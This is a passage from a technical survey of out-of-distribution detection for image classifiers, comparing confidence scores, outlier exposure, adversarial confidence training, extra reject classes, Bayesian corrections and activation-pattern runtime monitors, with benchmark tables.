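On average, overlap reduced performance more than extrapolation and ambiguity combined. This matters for the debate about ReLU networks, where the usual worry is that confidence grows as the networks extrapolate. But overlap was the larger cause only for the three collections of colour photographs and was the smaller one for digits and clothing. CIFAR-100 alone contributed almost half of the total.

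The method depends on the clusters describing the training features well. If they do not, the density score misses pictures that a better score could catch, and the method counts these as overlap. Pearce and colleagues tuned the clusters carefully and found they worked better than another common density estimate, but this does not rule out the problem.

Even a perfectly accurate density estimate can exaggerate overlap. Suppose a network has a single feature that is normally distributed with mean 0, and its standard deviation is 1 on familiar pictures and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones. The familiar density is highest at 0, where the unfamiliar pictures lie, so the density score has an AUROC of about 0.06, and the method would attribute 94 points to overlap. Yet rejecting every value within 0.2 of zero would catch 95% of unfamiliar pictures and only 16% of familiar ones. The 7.4 points are therefore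 better treated as an upper estimate of overlap.

Li and colleagues measured overlap differently, by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures and testing it on held-out pictures of both kinds. Real monitors cannot do this because they have no unfamiliar pictures to train on. With the very large ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it. In the single-feature example, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing.

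### The cat-dog argument

Li and colleagues argue that these errors follow from what classifiers learn. Training on cats and dogs rewards features that separate the two, so a classifier may label an airplane a cat with high confidence, without any evidence that the picture shows an animal. They conclude that confidence indicates which trained label fits best, and that no adjustment to the score can make it indicate whether any label fits.

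Pearce and colleagues had argued four years earlier that confidence must carry some information about unfamiliarity, because it regularly detects unfamiliar inputs much better than chance. The two positions are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose one feature responds to pointed ears and raises the cat logit from 0 to 4, and another responds to floppy ears and does the same for the dog logit. Every cat or dog picture triggers exactly one of these features, so its confidence is 0.982. An airplane picture that triggers neither gets 0.5, but one with a sharp tail fin triggers the pointed-ear feature and also gets 0.982.

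If a fifth of airplane pictures show such a fin, the AUROC is 0.90, since ties count as half. Confidence is then informative about airplanes in general, but no threshold separates the fin pictures from cats. If every airplane had the fin, the AUROC would drop to 0.5. How common such coincidences will be cannot be predicted from the training pictures, so Li and colleagues are right that training on cats and dogs guarantees nothing about airplanes. Their argument does not show that coincidences are common enough to make confidence useless, and most benchmark results suggest that they are not.

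Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with confidences distributed almost exactly as they were for real trucks. In another test, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. High confidence in that test would reflect some resemblance between dogs and cats, but dogs hardly look like trucks.

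Large networks can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues found chance-level results on striped textures for both ResNets and transformers trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 placed many striped pictures far from any boundary between classes.

Confidence also fails by dropping on familiar pictures. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several trained classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. A classifier should split its probability between the possible labels, which lowers confidence even though nothing in the picture is unknown. Li and colleagues compared these pictures with ImageNet-OOD and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. An operator who monitors cluttered scenes should therefore expect a lower AUROC than the benchmark average.

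### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ in how well their confidence detects unfamiliar pictures, because training starts from random weights. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 from five random initializations and tested them on SVHN's street-number digits. With the usual training loss, the AUROC of confidence averaged 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Some runs were highly confident on digits that looked like none of the CIFAR-10 classes. For CIFAR-100 test images, which are more like CIFAR-10's photographs, the average was 86.1% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

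The results of Pearce and colleagues suggest a similar amount of variation. Their mean AUROC for CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 1.1 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs. The standard error of the accuracy is only 0.1 points. An engineer therefore can't rely on test accuracy to identify a run whose confidence is unusually poor at separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

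Benchmarks on ImageNet rarely measure this variation. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses three training runs for its smaller collections but uses publicly available networks for ImageNet, where training takes more compute. The ResNet-50 scores above therefore come from one set of weights, and another training run could score higher or lower.

### Classifiers trained on a narrow domain

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 cover many kinds of object, whereas a medical classifier may be trained on only one kind of tissue. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that narrow training data makes a network discard the information that would show that a picture comes from a different domain. If every training picture is an X-ray, recognising that a picture is an X-ray does not help predict the disease, so training does not favour keeping that information.

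The proof covers an idealised case in which a picture consists of class features, which determine the label within the training data, and domain features, which identify the kind of picture and are independent of the class features. Training optimises for an internal representation that keeps everything needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. Since the training pictures are all of one kind and the domain features do not help predict the label, the best representation contains no information about the domain features.

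Real training does not compress this strictly, and the two kinds of feature are rarely independent. To test the idea, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on narrow collections, leaving out a third of the classes each time. They compared how often a confidence threshold accepted pictures from the left-out classes and from unrelated collections, such as digits, street numbers and everyday photographs. The table shows the FPR@95 for five of the eleven narrow collections.

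| Training data | Left-out classes | Unrelated collections |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Satellite pictures | 41.3% | 49.8% |
| Food | 74.9% | 63.7% |
| Waste items | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 84.2% | 76.6% |

The satellite classifier accepted pictures of digits and everyday scenes more often than satellite pictures of unknown land types. A picture that looks very different from the training images to a person is not necessarily easier for a narrow classifier to reject.

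For the colon tissue classifier, the confidence threshold accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays, 38.2% of MNIST digits and 96.1% of textures. The result for textures is slightly worse than an uninformative score would give. The abstract gives 53% as the result for MNIST, but this is the average over all eight unrelated collections. Chest X-rays were the easiest to detect even though they are also medical images, which an explanation based only on lost domain information does not predict.

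The penultimate features also retained much of the domain information, more than the idealised theorem allows, and confidence did not use it. For the same colon network, a score based on the distance from a picture's features to the nearest class average accepted only 12.5% of the unrelated pictures, while confidence accepted 53.0%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not directly measure how much information the networks discard.

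Pearce and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They adapted a pretrained EfficientNet-B1 separately to satellite pictures, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans, and tested each network on the other four collections. Confidence had a mean AUROC of 99.0%, and 99.7% for the satellite classifier. The two studies used different unfamiliar collections, and Yang and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data with a high initial learning rate, which may have overwritten more of the pretrained features. Either difference could explain the gap, so pretraining alone does not guarantee that a narrow classifier will be less confident on unrelated pictures.

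### Why benchmark averages do not isolate empty regions

These benchmarks do not record which activation region a picture falls in. In large networks like those that He and colleagues examined, even a new picture from a known class probably falls in a region with no training data. A benchmark on such a network therefore mostly compares pictures from known and unknown classes that both fall in such regions. An AUROC of 0.85 shows that confidence separates the two groups, but the absence of training data cannot be the reason, because both groups share it.

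The groups differ in several other ways, including their classes, backgrounds and photographic style. Lee and Kang (2026) show in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* how easily a detector can exploit such differences. They fitted detectors on half of an unfamiliar collection and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other unfamiliar collections. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a linear detector on the features had an AUROC of 94.5% in the first test but 74.7% in the second, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. A score that needed no unfamiliar examples reached 80.8%.

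Confidence has no adjustable constant to fit on unfamiliar images, so such fitting can't inflate its results. The results still depend on which datasets a benchmark includes and how it weights them. The ResNet-50's near-OOD FPR@95 is 65.7% if SSB-hard and NINCO count equally and 72.6% if every image counts equally. The figures differ because SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images as NINCO. An operator whose unknown images come from other sources can't predict their own result from either figure.

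Pretraining also complicates these benchmarks, because the "unknown" classes may have been in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that the AUROC of confidence generally rose with accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC rose sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no change in accuracy. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on pictures of the supposedly unknown classes.

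A direct test of empty regions would record each picture's activation region and compare pictures of the same class and style that differ only in whether their region contains training data. This is hard to arrange in large networks because few new pictures share a region with a training picture. A more practical test would use only pictures from empty regions and compare those from familiar classes with those from unknown classes, matched for style and distance from the nearest training picture. It would measure whether confidence differs when a picture's class is missing from the training data.

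## Experiments that train or alter networks to be unsure away from data

Ordinary training constrains a classifier's confidence only on the training images, so researchers have tried to constrain it elsewhere, either by also training on unfamiliar inputs or by changing how the network computes its probabilities. Several of these methods come with proofs, but most of the proofs concern inputs scaled far beyond valid pixel values.

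### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confidence on them. Training then minimises a sum of two parts:

average of −log p(correct class) over training pictures + λ · average of log p(top class) over noise images.

The left part is the usual training score. The right part is lowest when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes, it falls from 0 when confidence is 1 to −2.30 when confidence is 0.1. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with their smoothed noise. They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

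A network trained this way might become unsure on the training noise but stay confident on slightly different noise. The worst-case version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore runs the search for optimised noise before each training step, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and applies the penalty to the result. The search takes 40 steps during training and 200 in the final test.

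The table shows the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Pictures | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
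| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

CEDA corrected the network's overconfidence on the noise used in training, but on almost no nearby inputs. ACET raised the AUROC on optimised noise from 0.035 to 0.999, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also raised the AUROC on house numbers, which it had never trained on, from 0.850 to 0.981. On classrooms, however, the AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.858, so the training did not help a monitor detect them.

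The result was very different when the classifier was trained on house numbers: ACET cut mean confidence on the same classroom pictures from 0.722 to 0.148. This is probably because a house-number classifier can treat every scene photograph like noise without getting worse at its own task, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has to stay confident on many photographs.

Brightening static still produced overconfidence after training with ACET, as the theorem on ReLU networks implies. The median brightness factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When the brightened static was clipped to the valid pixel range, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET was more than 95% confident on only 3.4% of the images, but the SVHN network was that confident on 50.2%, even though its mean confidence on optimised noise was 0.101. The overconfidence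 apparently returned because the training noise was blurred and the brightened static was not.

Training against one search also gives no guarantee against a better one. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 with everyday photographs in place of noise. Such training makes confidence almost flat around the outliers, so a search that follows the slope can get stuck. To avoid this, they combined several kinds of search and started them from several versions of each image. Changes of at most 0.01 per pixel lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.402 on smoothed noise and from 0.993 to 0.046 on house numbers. The result casts doubt on the 0.999 in the earlier test but does not overturn it, because that test used a different network.

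### Training on photographs of other things

Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, replaces the noise with real images from outside the trained classes. Li and colleagues write the training score as

average of −log p(correct class) over training pictures + α · average of −(1/K) · Σ log p(k) over outliers,

where K is the number of classes and the sum runs over all of them. Equal probabilities again minimise the penalty. Unlike the noise penalty, this one grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero, so it keeps pushing hard against outliers that the network classifies with near-certainty.

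Meinke and colleagues compared standard training with outlier exposure on two tasks. The outliers for CIFAR-100 came from OpenImages, a large collection of general photographs. The other task was to classify nine kinds of animal from ImageNet, and its outliers came from ImageNet's other classes. The table gives the AUROC of confidence.

| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | Standard training | Outlier exposure |
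|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.777 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN house numbers | 0.819 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 0.764 | 1.000 |
| Nine kinds of animal | flowers | 0.923 | 0.969 |
| Nine kinds of animal | aircraft | 0.926 | 0.997 |
| Nine kinds of animal | cars | 0.927 | 0.999 |

Outlier exposure, which trains on photographs, improved a CIFAR-100 network's detection of classroom pictures. ACET, which trains on noise, had raised the AUROC on those pictures only from 0.690 to 0.698. But outlier exposure did not improve detection of CIFAR-10 pictures, which look much like CIFAR-100 pictures and contain related objects. It also left the network open to deliberate manipulation. When a search could change each pixel by 0.01, the AUROC fell below 0.02 in all six comparisons.

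Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using a collection called TIN-597 as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six unfamiliar collections, though not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. However, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted versions of familiar pictures, including photographs of the same classes from other collections and CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, snow, fog and other corruptions.

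A drop in accuracy is more serious than a drop in confidence. Since accuracy fell on shifted pictures, outlier exposure must have changed which class scored highest on some of them. If it had only brought the logits closer together, the top class would have stayed the same, and so would accuracy. A monitor could in principle reject the new errors, but an operator who wants the classifier to work in fog still gets fewer correct answers.

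Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell in the tests by Li and colleagues, whereas it barely changed in those by Meinke and colleagues, from 95.0% to 94.9%. The two teams used different outliers, and Li and colleagues put twice as many outliers as familiar pictures in each training step, which may have lowered accuracy further. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how the network is trained, and an engineer would have to measure it on the shifts that the classifier is likely to encounter.

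### An added class for unknown inputs

An engineer can also use outliers to train a reject class, an extra class for "anything else". The monitor then raises an alarm when this class has a high probability, rather than when confidence is low, because confidence would be high on a picture that the network firmly assigns to this class.

Li and colleagues tested how far an extra class for unknown inputs generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-100 classes keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice. A language model's comparison of the class names placed bottles and cans closer to cups and skyscrapers, and hamsters and mice closer to keyboard and porcupine.

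This test used only two classes of outliers, so it shows what the method depends on rather than how well it usually works. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) used 300,000 random images as outliers. It also introduced PreLoad, an extra class whose logit depends on the squares of the penultimate features. The table gives the FPR@95, averaged over six collections, two of which are noise.

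| Training data | Standard training | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

With varied outliers, an ordinary extra class did as well as PreLoad and mostly better than outlier exposure. The two extra-class methods gave different results far from the data. Rashid and colleagues multiplied random static by 10,000 and again measured the share accepted. CIFAR-10 networks accepted 100% of it with standard training and with outlier exposure, and 0% with PreLoad. With an ordinary extra class they accepted 20%, with an error of 20 points over five runs. Four runs that reject everything and one that accepts everything would produce those figures. Training had evidently given the extra class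 the steepest logit along these rays in some runs but not in others, and the method does not control which.

PreLoad settles this by design. Its extra logit is

w₁·g₁² + w₂·g₂² + … + b,

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the penultimate features and training can only choose positive values for the weights w. A trained class's logit grows in proportion to the features, so the squares eventually overtake it. Suppose there is one feature g, a trained class has the logit 2g, and the extra class has the logit 0.1g² − 3. At g = 5 the logits are 10 and −0.5, and the trained class wins easily. At g = 30 they are 60 and 87. The lead changes at about g = 21.

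Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any network with this extra class, no trained class's probability tends to 1 as an input is scaled up. They also prove that for ReLU networks, under a mild condition, the extra class eventually becomes the most probable for almost any input. The second proof requires at least one feature to keep growing with the scale. If all the features settle at fixed values, a trained class may remain the most probable, and its probability could still be 0.999.

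Neither result covers valid images. A photograph of an unknown animal may produce features of typical length, and the squares then give the extra class no special advantage. On such images PreLoad relies on its training outliers, as the ordinary extra class does, which would explain why the two perform similarly in the table.

### A discriminator that limits confidence

Meinke and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a small separate network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. Their system, ProoD, computes the probability of each class as

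p(class) = q · p(class according to the classifier) + (1 − q) / K.

The final probabilities are a weighted average, with weight q on the classifier's probabilities and weight 1 − q on a uniform distribution over the K classes. Confidence therefore cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K, however certain the classifier is. With ten classes and q = 0.2, the limit is 0.28.

With this formula, constraining the discriminator is enough to control the whole system. The discriminator's last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, and all the final weights that multiply them are negative. If at least one of those outputs keeps growing along a ray, the discriminator's logit falls without limit, q tends to 0, and confidence tends to 1/K. The theorem requires this growth, which occurred in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked. For an engineer who wants to keep a plain confidence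 threshold, this result is stronger than PreLoad's because the largest probability itself tends to its minimum.

The theorem is again about unlimited scaling. Confidence may rise at first, and the theorem does not give the distance at which it begins to fall.

ProoD has a separate guarantee that does apply to valid images. It covers every valid image that differs from a given outlier by at most 0.01 per pixel. Layer by layer, the method calculates bounds on the lowest and highest values that each unit in the discriminator could take over these images. The result is an upper limit on q, which in turn limits confidence on all of them. Training lowers these limits on the outliers. Only the discriminator has to be simple enough for such bounds, so the classifier can have any design. An earlier method that certified the classifier itself reached about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ProoD reached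 95.0%.

For the animal classifier, ProoD's AUROC on unaltered flower pictures was 0.969. Its guaranteed AUROC was 0.575, so even if someone altered every flower picture in the worst way within the limit, a familiar picture would still score higher than a flower picture in at least 57.5% of pairs. The strongest attack Meinke and colleagues found lowered the AUROC to 0.580, so the guarantee is nearly exact. The guaranteed AUROC is much better than outlier exposure's 0.002 under attack, but still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For CIFAR-100, the guaranteed values were lower, between 0.09 and 0.225.

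The guarantee also has to be calculated from an outlier that is already available. For a new photograph of an unknown object, the calculation may return a limit close to 1, which is correct but not useful. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful worst-case guarantee for FPR@95. An operator with a fixed threshold therefore can't get a meaningful limit on how many manipulated outliers will pass.

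### Uncertainty about the weights

Bayesian methods start from the idea that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. These settings may agree near the data and disagree elsewhere, so averaging their predictions should lower confidence where there is little data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) applies this to an already trained network, without retraining, by using a Laplace approximation. This method places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrow in directions where a change would quickly worsen the fit and wide where it would not.

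Take a network with two classes and a single logit f, positive for one class and negative for the other. Averaging over the weights has approximately the same effect as replacing f with

z = f / √(1 + (π/8) · v),

where v is the variance of the logit that results from uncertainty about the weights. The sign of z is the same as that of f, so the label does not change. If v is near zero, z is close to f and the network keeps its usual confidence. A large v brings z closer to zero and confidence closer to 0.5.

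Scaling an input by a large factor makes f grow in proportion to the factor and v in proportion to the factor's square. The square root of v therefore grows at the same rate as f, so z approaches a finite value. The table describes a network with one feature, equal to the scale, and a final weight of 2. It shows the network's confidence at two levels of uncertainty about that weight.

| Scale | No uncertainty | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
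|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

Confidence no longer tends to 1, but it still rises with the input's scale. At a standard deviation of 1, a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the original input but accepts the scaled one, while at 3 it rejects both.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the last layer alone is enough to keep confidence below 1 in the limit. If m is the length of the last layer's weight vector and s² is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction, the limit is at most

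1 / (1 + e^(−r)), with r = m / (s · √(π/8)).

With m = 2 and s = 1, this gives 0.96, as in the table. With s = 0.1, the result differs from 1 only in the 14th decimal place, so a single well-determined direction can make the guarantee worthless. The theorem covers ReLU networks with two classes and inputs scaled without limit. It does not guarantee a confidence of 0.5, and it does not cover valid images. A similar theorem holds when all the layers have uncertain weights.

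Increasing the prior variance, which is the starting width of the distribution, lowers confidence on familiar pictures too. Kristiadi and colleagues choose a width that gives correct labels a high probability on familiar pictures and spreads probability evenly across the labels on random noise, so their correction also uses a chosen kind of unfamiliar input, though only to set one number.

On a two-class task from CIFAR-10, the last-layer correction lowered mean confidence on static scaled by 100 from 98.9% to 50.6% and raised the AUROC from 0.113 to 0.995. The gains were small on real photographs. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964 on house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 on LSUN. Mean confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the uncorrected network had already given most of them lower confidence than familiar pictures.

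On MNIST, the last-layer correction failed even on distant noise. With the noise scaled by 2,000, mean confidence was still 99.9% and the AUROC was only 0.096. A more detailed version covering all the layers reached an AUROC of 0.973. The last-layer failure does not contradict the theorem, because the guarantee is for two classes and MNIST has ten, but engineers cannot assume that the guarantee extends to more classes.

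Li and colleagues object to using uncertainty about the weights to detect unfamiliar inputs, because that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, while unknown objects remain as common as before. They illustrated this with a linear classifier that used fixed ResNet-18 features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training pictures, the Bayesian correction got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single set of weights.

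The objection is strong when the training pictures trigger all the features that an unknown object would, but weaker when the object triggers a combination of features that no training picture contains. More pictures of the usual kind don't constrain the weights in the direction of that combination, so the uncertainty there stays at its starting width. The small gains on house numbers and LSUN suggest that real photographs of unknown objects don't trigger such combinations often enough to help much.

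### What success on chosen inputs shows

Some researchers add training losses that use no outliers, hoping that a better internal representation will also give better confidence. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, removed four such losses one at a time from a CIFAR-10 classifier. These losses encouraged wide margins between classes, reconstruction of class prototypes, variety among the prototypes, and similar representations for pictures of the same class. None of the removals made a statistically significant difference. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 pictures was 0.833 with all the losses and between 0.826 and 0.836 in the variants with reported figures.

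This evidence is weak because Ray and Srivastava used three training runs per variant, which could easily miss a small effect, and they are inconsistent about which losses the full model includes. The result also doesn't bear on outlier exposure, since all four losses apply only to familiar pictures. It is consistent with the stronger experiments, in which large changes in confidence on unfamiliar inputs came from methods that referred to such inputs directly.

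Hein and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with standard training and with ACET. Accuracy and mean confidence on the test pictures were almost identical for the two methods, but confidence on optimised noise was 1.000 with standard training and 0.112 with ACET. The labelled pictures therefore do not determine a network's confidence on the noise, which also depends on the training method.

Training on outliers sets in advance how confident a network will be on those outliers and on pictures it processes similarly. Low confidence on these pictures shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about anything else. Test results can therefore depend on which pictures are chosen. For the CIFAR-100 network with outlier exposure, a test on pictures of classrooms would show perfect detection, while a test on CIFAR-10 pictures would show no improvement over standard training.

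## Monitors that check for nearby training data

An engineer can check whether the activity a new picture produces inside a classifier resembles the activity any training picture produced. The check doesn't require retraining the classifier to be less confident, or changing it in any other way. It also needs no examples of unfamiliar pictures, and it can raise an alarm even when confidence is high.

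### Stored on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor that checks the activations of one ReLU layer near the output. After training, they run the training pictures through the network again. For each picture that the network classifies correctly, they record whether each unit in the layer is on (1) or off (0) and store this pattern under the picture's class. When the network later labels a new picture "cat", the monitor raises an alarm if the Hamming distance (the number of units that differ) between the new pattern and every stored cat pattern exceeds a chosen tolerance.

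Suppose the layer has five units and the stored cat patterns are 11010, 11000 and 10010. A new picture with the pattern 11011 differs from the first of these in one unit, so a monitor with a tolerance of 0 raises an alarm and one with a tolerance of 1 accepts it. The pattern 00101 differs from every stored pattern in at least four units. Of the 32 possible patterns, the monitor accepts 3 at a tolerance of 0, 13 at 1, 25 at 2 and 31 at 3, so a tolerance set slightly too high makes it useless.

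Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in binary decision diagrams, which allow fast lookup but in practice handle only about 200 units. In larger layers, they monitor only the units that most influence the class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes some later versions that count the differing units directly instead of using the diagrams.

The table shows results for a network trained on MNIST and one trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For GTSRB, the monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of the layer's 84 units.

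| Task | Tolerance | Pictures that raised an alarm | Share of alarms that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The MNIST network misclassified 119 of 10,000 pictures, or 1.19%. Among the pictures that triggered an alarm at a tolerance of 2, the error rate was 32%. But at that tolerance the monitor caught only 19 of the 119 errors, compared with 82 at a tolerance of 0. The stop-sign percentages fit a test of just 240 pictures, in which case 54.54% means six errors in 11 alarms.

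Cheng and colleagues argue that every alarm is genuine, because it proves that no stored pattern is close, and that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. But an alarm does not prove that the network's label is wrong. At a tolerance of 0, about nine in ten MNIST alarms were for digits that the network had labelled correctly.

### Ordinary pictures in empty regions

The states of all the hidden units together define an activation region, but this monitor uses only those in one layer. Many regions share the same pattern in that layer, which helps explain why 92% of the MNIST digits matched a stored pattern exactly.

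With all hidden units included, exact matches become rare. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) write in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* that test pictures "overwhelmingly" produce patterns that no training picture produced, though they state this as background to their method, not as a measured rate. He and colleagues provide indirect support, since they found that test pictures in sufficiently wide networks hardly ever shared a region even with each other. A monitor therefore needs some tolerance, because one that raised an alarm for every region without training pictures would reject most ordinary pictures.

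Tolerance can work because pictures of the same class tend to have similar patterns. He et al. classified MNIST digits by the classes of the digits with the nearest patterns, with 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy for five convolutional networks.

There is also a statistical reason to look beyond a single region. Suppose a region contains n training pictures. A standard bound, which Ji and colleagues take as their starting point, states that with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate in the region is at most

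observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05, the added margin for a region with one training picture is 1.36, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 185 pictures. For a region with no training pictures, n is zero and the bound is infinite.

Ji and colleagues therefore also use evidence from other regions. They weight each training picture by e^(−d²/(2ρ²)), where d is the Hamming distance, the number of units in the last ReLU layer that are on for one picture and off for the other, and ρ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With ρ = 2, a training picture that differs from the new one in one unit has a weight of 0.88. The weight falls to 0.14 at four units and almost zero at eight. Their score combines the weighted training errors with a penalty that is larger when there are fewer training pictures nearby.

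The table compares this score with confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last two rows measure failure prediction.

| Task | Network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect CIFAR-100 pictures | VGG16 | 0.829 | 0.858 |
| Detect CIFAR-100 pictures | ResNet-50 | 0.827 | 0.862 |
| Detect SVHN house numbers | VGG16 | 0.850 | 0.886 |
| Detect SVHN house numbers | ResNet-50 | 0.858 | 0.915 |
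| Rank correct above wrong answers | VGG16 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| Rank correct above wrong answers | ResNet-50 | 0.895 | 0.889 |

Density scores helped detect unknown classes but did little to help find errors on familiar ones. Mammals and vehicles from CIFAR-100, which look most like the CIFAR-10 classes, tended to get the most favourable density scores. This trend was weaker for every other score Ji and colleagues tried, including confidence. A density monitor is therefore most likely to miss unknown classes that resemble the training classes.

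Ji and colleagues also prove a bound for their score, but the bound is on an error rate averaged over neighbouring regions. That average can differ from the error rate in the picture's own region, so the measured AUROCs are better evidence that the score works.

### Boxes around feature values

On-off patterns do not record how strongly a unit responds. In a ReLU network whose constants are all zero, multiplying every pixel by 1,000 leaves each unit in the same state, so a pattern monitor that accepts the original picture also accepts the scaled one. The theorem by Hein and colleagues predicts near-certain confidence on the scaled picture.

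In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead store the range of each unit's values. For each class, they collect the values that correctly classified training pictures produce in a layer and cluster pictures with similar values. They then draw a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of every unit. The monitor accepts a new picture only if its values fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class. If several layers have boxes, the picture must pass at every one.

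In their small worked example, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 for one unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the other. The point (0.02, 0.30) is inside this box and (0.30, 0.30) is outside, although both units are active in both cases. In a network without bias terms, multiplying a picture's pixel values by a large enough factor pushes any active unit out of its range, so a box monitor catches these inputs.

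To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the rest as unknown. They compared the boxes with confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, which did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. For example, a network trained on three kinds of clothing tended to give nearly full confidence to pictures of a fourth kind, as it did to pictures of the first three. But two fixed thresholds do not show how well confidence ranks pictures of known classes above pictures of unknown ones, and a higher threshold might have separated them better.

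The boxes were also faster. Checking 10,000 MNIST digits took 2 seconds with four layers of boxes and 17 seconds with one layer of on-off patterns. The pattern monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units.

Monitors in general did much worse in a broader test. Ferreira and colleagues ran three monitors on 79 datasets that covered unknown classes, sensor noise, meaningless pictures, shifted pictures and deliberate attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random.

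### From boxes to graded scores

A box extends to the most extreme value in its cluster, so a single odd training picture can stretch it. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lowest and highest values with an interval that should contain about 95% of a unit's values, assuming they follow a bell curve. The monitor raises an alarm if too few units have values inside their intervals. An earlier version used one set of intervals for each class, while the 2024 version first clusters the pictures, as the box monitor does, and fits separate intervals to each cluster.

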